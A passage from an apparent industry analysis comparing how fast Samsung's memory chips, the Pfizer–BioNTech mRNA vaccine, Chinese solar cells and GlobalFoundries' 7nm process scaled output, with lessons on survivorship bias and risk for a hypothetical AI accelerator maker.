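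Samsung also bought its machines abroad. South Korea still imported 97% of its chipmaking equipment in 1989 (Shin, 2015, *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity*). Samsung concentrated on running the machines well. When a chip's yield was too low, the company formed a team of researchers, engineers and production workers under senior managers to check every possible cause.

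The price of a 64-kilobit DRAM fell from about $3 in mid-1984, just before Samsung entered the market, to about 30 cents a year later. In 1984 and 1985 Samsung invested three times as much in semiconductors as it earned from selling them, and by the end of 1986 it had lost about $250 million. The rest of the Samsung group, especially its profitable telecommunications and electronics businesses, paid for the losses.

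DRAM prices rose sharply from late 1987, partly because of a trade dispute. Japan had agreed with the United States in 1986 to stop selling chips too cheaply, and its companies then cut production of 256-kilobit DRAMs just as American computer makers needed more. Kim cites an estimate that Samsung recovered five years of investment within one year.

Samsung's share of world memory sales was 1.4% in 1986, 5.6% in 1988 and 10.2% in 1993. Sales shares give only a rough idea of when its output rose tenfold. Its share quadrupled by 1988, so its sales would have risen tenfold by then only if the whole market had grown to 2.5 times its 1986 size. By 1993 the market needed to have grown by only about 40%, and it had grown by much more. Samsung's sales therefore took between two and seven years to rise tenfold, and some of the rise came from higher prices.

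Other Korean companies tried the same thing at the same time. To avoid competing with Japanese companies, Hyundai chose a type of memory that was harder to make, and it could not get an acceptable yield until late 1985. It switched to DRAM using designs from a small American company, but most of them failed in mass production, and the yield of one stayed below 30%. Hyundai learned the process by making chips for Texas Instruments and first made a profit in 1988. Goldstar, now LG, waited until 1989 to enter the DRAM market and bought its technology from Hitachi. All three companies had rich parent groups, so their results differed largely because of the products they chose and the quality of the designs they bought.

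Samsung later overtook the leaders by developing two generations, its 4-megabit and 16-megabit chips, at almost the same time. It brought the 16-megabit chip into mass production in two years, when the earlier leaders had needed three, and became the largest DRAM maker in 1992. Shin calls this a dynamic catch-up strategy. Japanese companies had used it against the Americans more than ten years earlier, after repeatedly mastering one generation just as their rivals launched the next. An accelerator start-up with only one design team is likely to have the same problem.

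An accelerator entrant can buy proven technology from others, as Samsung did, and using TSMC makes that even easier. But it will struggle to make a chip that customers can swap in as easily as Samsung's DRAM. Computer makers could replace one company's 256-kilobit DRAM with another's without rewriting any software, so Samsung could sell its chips as soon as they were cheap and reliable. An entrant's accelerator needs its own software and customers willing to adapt their models to it.

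### Three billion doses of vaccine

Pfizer and the German company BioNTech raised production of their mRNA vaccine by an estimated factor of ten in about a year. No company had sold an mRNA vaccine before American regulators authorised theirs in December 2020. The two companies had shipped almost 33 million doses by 11 January 2021. By the end of that month they had supplied 65 million, according to S&P Global (2021), which works out at about 1.6 million a day between the two dates. Pfizer's *Expanding COVID-19 Manufacturing Efforts to Increase Global Vaccine Access* puts production for the whole of 2021 at more than 3 billion doses, an average of over 8 million a day. If output rose steadily, it ended the year at about nine times January's rate. The true rise may have been somewhat smaller, because the January figures count deliveries and BioNTech said it had already produced many more doses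 than it had shipped.

Pfizer already had large vial-filling factories in Belgium and Michigan, and more than 20 contract manufacturers joined its network. The hardest new step was wrapping the mRNA in tiny particles of fat, which happens when two streams of liquid meet in a small mixer. A larger mixer might have produced different particles, so Pfizer ran up to eight sets of pumps and small mixers on one production line, much as TSMC copied its existing CoWoS lines.

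Some of the increase needed no new equipment. Pharmacists had found that each vial held enough liquid for six doses instead of five, and the companies changed the label, which raised the number of doses by 20%. At about the same time, they raised their 2021 production target from 1.3 billion doses to 2 billion. The new target included the sixth dose, according to S&P Global, and that dose accounts for more than a third of the rise. Pfizer also cut the time needed for a batch from 110 days to 60. An accelerator maker gets a gain similar to the sixth dose when it sets its specification low enough for more dies to pass.

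Pfizer risked more than $2 billion, including $500 million on manufacturing, before it knew whether its COVID-19 vaccine would work. Governments took on much of the demand risk by ordering in advance, and they kept ordering. In June 2021 the American government agreed to buy 500 million doses for poorer countries (BioNTech, 2021).

Raw material shortages were the main problem at first, and the companies halved their 2020 production target from 100 million doses to 50 million. Demand later fell, and in 2023 Pfizer wrote off about $900 million of vaccine inventory.

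Like the vaccine makers, an accelerator entrant can use contract manufacturers and can have large orders before production starts. The vaccine makers' physical task was much smaller, though, because a dose contains 30 micrograms of mRNA and 3 billion doses contain only about 90 kilograms. The hypothetical entrant would need 27,000 processor wafers a year to make 500,000 accelerators, and each wafer takes months to make.

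### Chinese solar cells

China made roughly 0.1 gigawatts of solar cells in 2005, about 1 gigawatt in 2007 and more than 10 gigawatts in 2010. Estimates for the early years vary, but in all of them output rose tenfold twice, each time in two to three years.

The companies bought much of their production equipment from Germany, the United States and other countries. Equipment makers sold complete lines and helped set them up, so a new company could start with a process that already worked. Making a solar cell is also much simpler than making a processor. It takes perhaps a dozen main steps, and a small defect usually makes the cell a little less efficient instead of useless, so the maker can still sell it at a lower price.

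Germany and other European countries created much of the demand for solar panels by guaranteeing panel owners a high price for their electricity. Manufacturers had no guarantee of sales, and they shared the risk with the Chinese banks and local governments that financed them.

Suntech, founded in 2001, shows how rapid expansion could go wrong. Within ten years it became one of the world's largest makers of solar panels. Purified silicon was scarce while Suntech grew, and spot prices passed $400 a kilogram in 2008, so solar companies signed long-term contracts to secure their supply. New silicon plants then opened, and the price fell below $100 by the end of 2009. In 2011 Suntech took a charge of about $200 million to get out of a ten-year contract with its American supplier MEMC. Suntech's competitors had also expanded, panel prices collapsed, and in March 2013 Suntech failed to repay $541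 million of bonds.

An accelerator entrant that signs a five-year memory contract at today's shortage prices could end up paying more than the market price, as Suntech did, if new fabs open in 2028 and demand for AI falls. The safest contract for an entrant has a price that follows the market, even if the volume is fixed.

### GlobalFoundries stops at 7nm

GlobalFoundries was an unusually well-funded entrant. It began in 2009, when AMD separated its factories from its chip-design business and an investment company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi paid for their expansion. It later took over the Singaporean foundry Chartered and IBM's chip factories, and built a new fab in New York State.

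AMD was GlobalFoundries' main customer and had promised to buy a minimum number of wafers. In 2012, AMD needed fewer than it had promised and agreed to pay GlobalFoundries $320 million to reduce the commitment. GlobalFoundries then struggled to develop its own 14nm process and licensed Samsung's in 2014. The licensed process worked well enough for AMD to use it for its successful Ryzen processors, launched in 2017.

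For 7nm, GlobalFoundries went back to developing its own process, and it had started installing EUV machines when it stopped the work indefinitely on 27 August 2018. It said that most of its customers did not need 7nm chips soon and that it would put the money into older processes. The same day, AMD announced that TSMC would make all of AMD's 7nm products. GlobalFoundries never made 7nm chips in volume, so it never achieved a tenfold rise in their output.

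A new process costs about the same to develop however many wafers the foundry sells. Suppose development costs $2 billion. Over five years, a foundry that sells 100,000 wafers a month has to recover about $330 per wafer, while one that sells 10,000 a month has to recover about $3,300. The smaller foundry has to charge more or lose money, and its yield will probably be worse too because it has had less practice.

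An accelerator entrant that uses TSMC's manufacturing process avoids the cost of developing its own, but it still has to recover its design costs from a small number of chips. It also has fewer suppliers to choose from, because after 2018 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel continued to develop leading-edge processes outside China. An entrant that cannot get enough wafers from TSMC now has two alternatives, down from three.

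### The entrants missing from the record

Most of these cases are famous because they succeeded. Shin notes the same weakness in economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron's influential theory of how poorer countries catch up. Gerschenkron studied successful latecomers, so his theory explains little about those that failed.

Suppose 20 companies enter an industry, three of them raise output tenfold in three years, and the other 17 stall or close. A history of only the three successful companies would show that a tenfold rise takes three years, but it would omit the 15% success rate, which an investor choosing among the 20 at the start needs to know.

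Failures in the memory industry are better documented than most because the companies were large. Mostek, an American DRAM maker, went from 11% of the market to nothing after prices crashed in 1985, and about 10,000 people lost their jobs, according to a Cadence blog. Intel, National Semiconductor, Fairchild and AMD also left the DRAM business. Cadence's *The Great Escape, Part I* reports that almost all the pioneers of the 1970s and 1980s were gone by the late 2000s. The German company Qimonda went bankrupt in 2009, as did Elpida, Japan's last large DRAM maker, in 2012 after five quarters of losses, according to The Asia Business Daily. These were established producers with experience and customers. Samsung was also losing money in the crash that destroyed Mostek.

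Small failures are harder to find than large ones. The German company CureVac also developed an mRNA vaccine in 2020 and arranged for factories to make hundreds of millions of doses. The vaccine proved only 48% effective, and CureVac withdrew it in October 2021. This failure is well known because CureVac was a listed company running a large public trial. A chip start-up that runs out of money before its first tape-out may leave little public record beyond a few press releases.

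The same bias affects the choice of wartime examples. Naval Gazing's *Liberty Ships Part 3* reports that American industry as a whole produced only about 60% of the output targeted in February 1942, while shipbuilding met its targets. People remember the Liberty ships partly because shipbuilding did better than industry as a whole. *Mobilizing U.S. Industry in World War II* argues that sentimental myths about wartime production have also made its lessons harder to understand.

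The choice of starting date can also make a rise look faster. Samsung had some experience making simpler chips before 1983, and its tenfold rise looks quick partly because the count begins just as sales take off. Nvidia's growth likewise looks very different when measured from 2022 than from 2007.

### From one year to seven

| Case | Output | Time to tenfold | Capacity that existed | Who risked weak demand | What went wrong |
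|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft | 921 to about 2,100 in 1939; 96,318 in 1944 | 1.5–2.5 years | Aircraft and car factories | US government | Missed early targets |
| US merchant ships | 1 million tons in 1941; 19 million in 1943 | Under 2 years | Steelworks and some yards | US government | Cracked hulls |
| Samsung memory | 1.4% of the market in 1986; 10.2% in 1993 | 2–7 years | Electronics factories, some chipmaking | The Samsung group | Prices fell 90% |
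| mRNA vaccine | 1.6 million doses a day in January 2021; 8 million on average that year | About 1 year | Drug factories and contractors | Mostly governments | Short of raw materials |
| Chinese solar cells | 0.1 gigawatts in 2005; over 10 in 2010 | 2–3 years | Little, but complete lines for sale | Makers, banks and local governments | Overcapacity and bankruptcies |
| GlobalFoundries 7nm | None | Never | A working 14nm fab | GlobalFoundries and its owner | Too few customers |

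The successful cases took between one and seven years, and most took less than three. TSMC's CoWoS lines grew about eightfold in three years, and the number of Nvidia's accelerators took about four years to rise tenfold, which puts both towards the slower end of that range.

In the three fastest cases, a government promised to buy the output before the factories were ready. That promise mattered more than money alone. Samsung and GlobalFoundries both had owners who could afford large losses, but Samsung had to win customers in a falling market, and GlobalFoundries lost its most important customer. Samsung kept going for the four years prices took to recover, helped by some luck.

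Producers also grew faster when they could copy something that worked. The shipyards built 2,580 ships to one design, Pfizer installed many copies of one small mixer, and the solar companies bought whole production lines. Samsung began with Micron's designs, while Hyundai lost about two years on designs that could not be mass-produced. GlobalFoundries succeeded with a licensed process and gave up on the one it was developing itself.

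Wartime shipbuilders probably also had a strong claim on steel and machinery that other American industries wanted. An accelerator entrant can find a committed buyer and use a proven process, but it cannot require TSMC or SK Hynix to serve it first.

These times also leave out the work before production. Calship needed 13 months to get from an empty site to a finished ship. Samsung had a working chip nine months after it decided to enter the business, and Pfizer's vaccine took 11 months from the first reported cases of COVID-19 to authorisation. A new accelerator usually takes about three years from first plan to full volume, so an entrant can take longer to reach its first large production run than the shipyards took to raise output tenfold.
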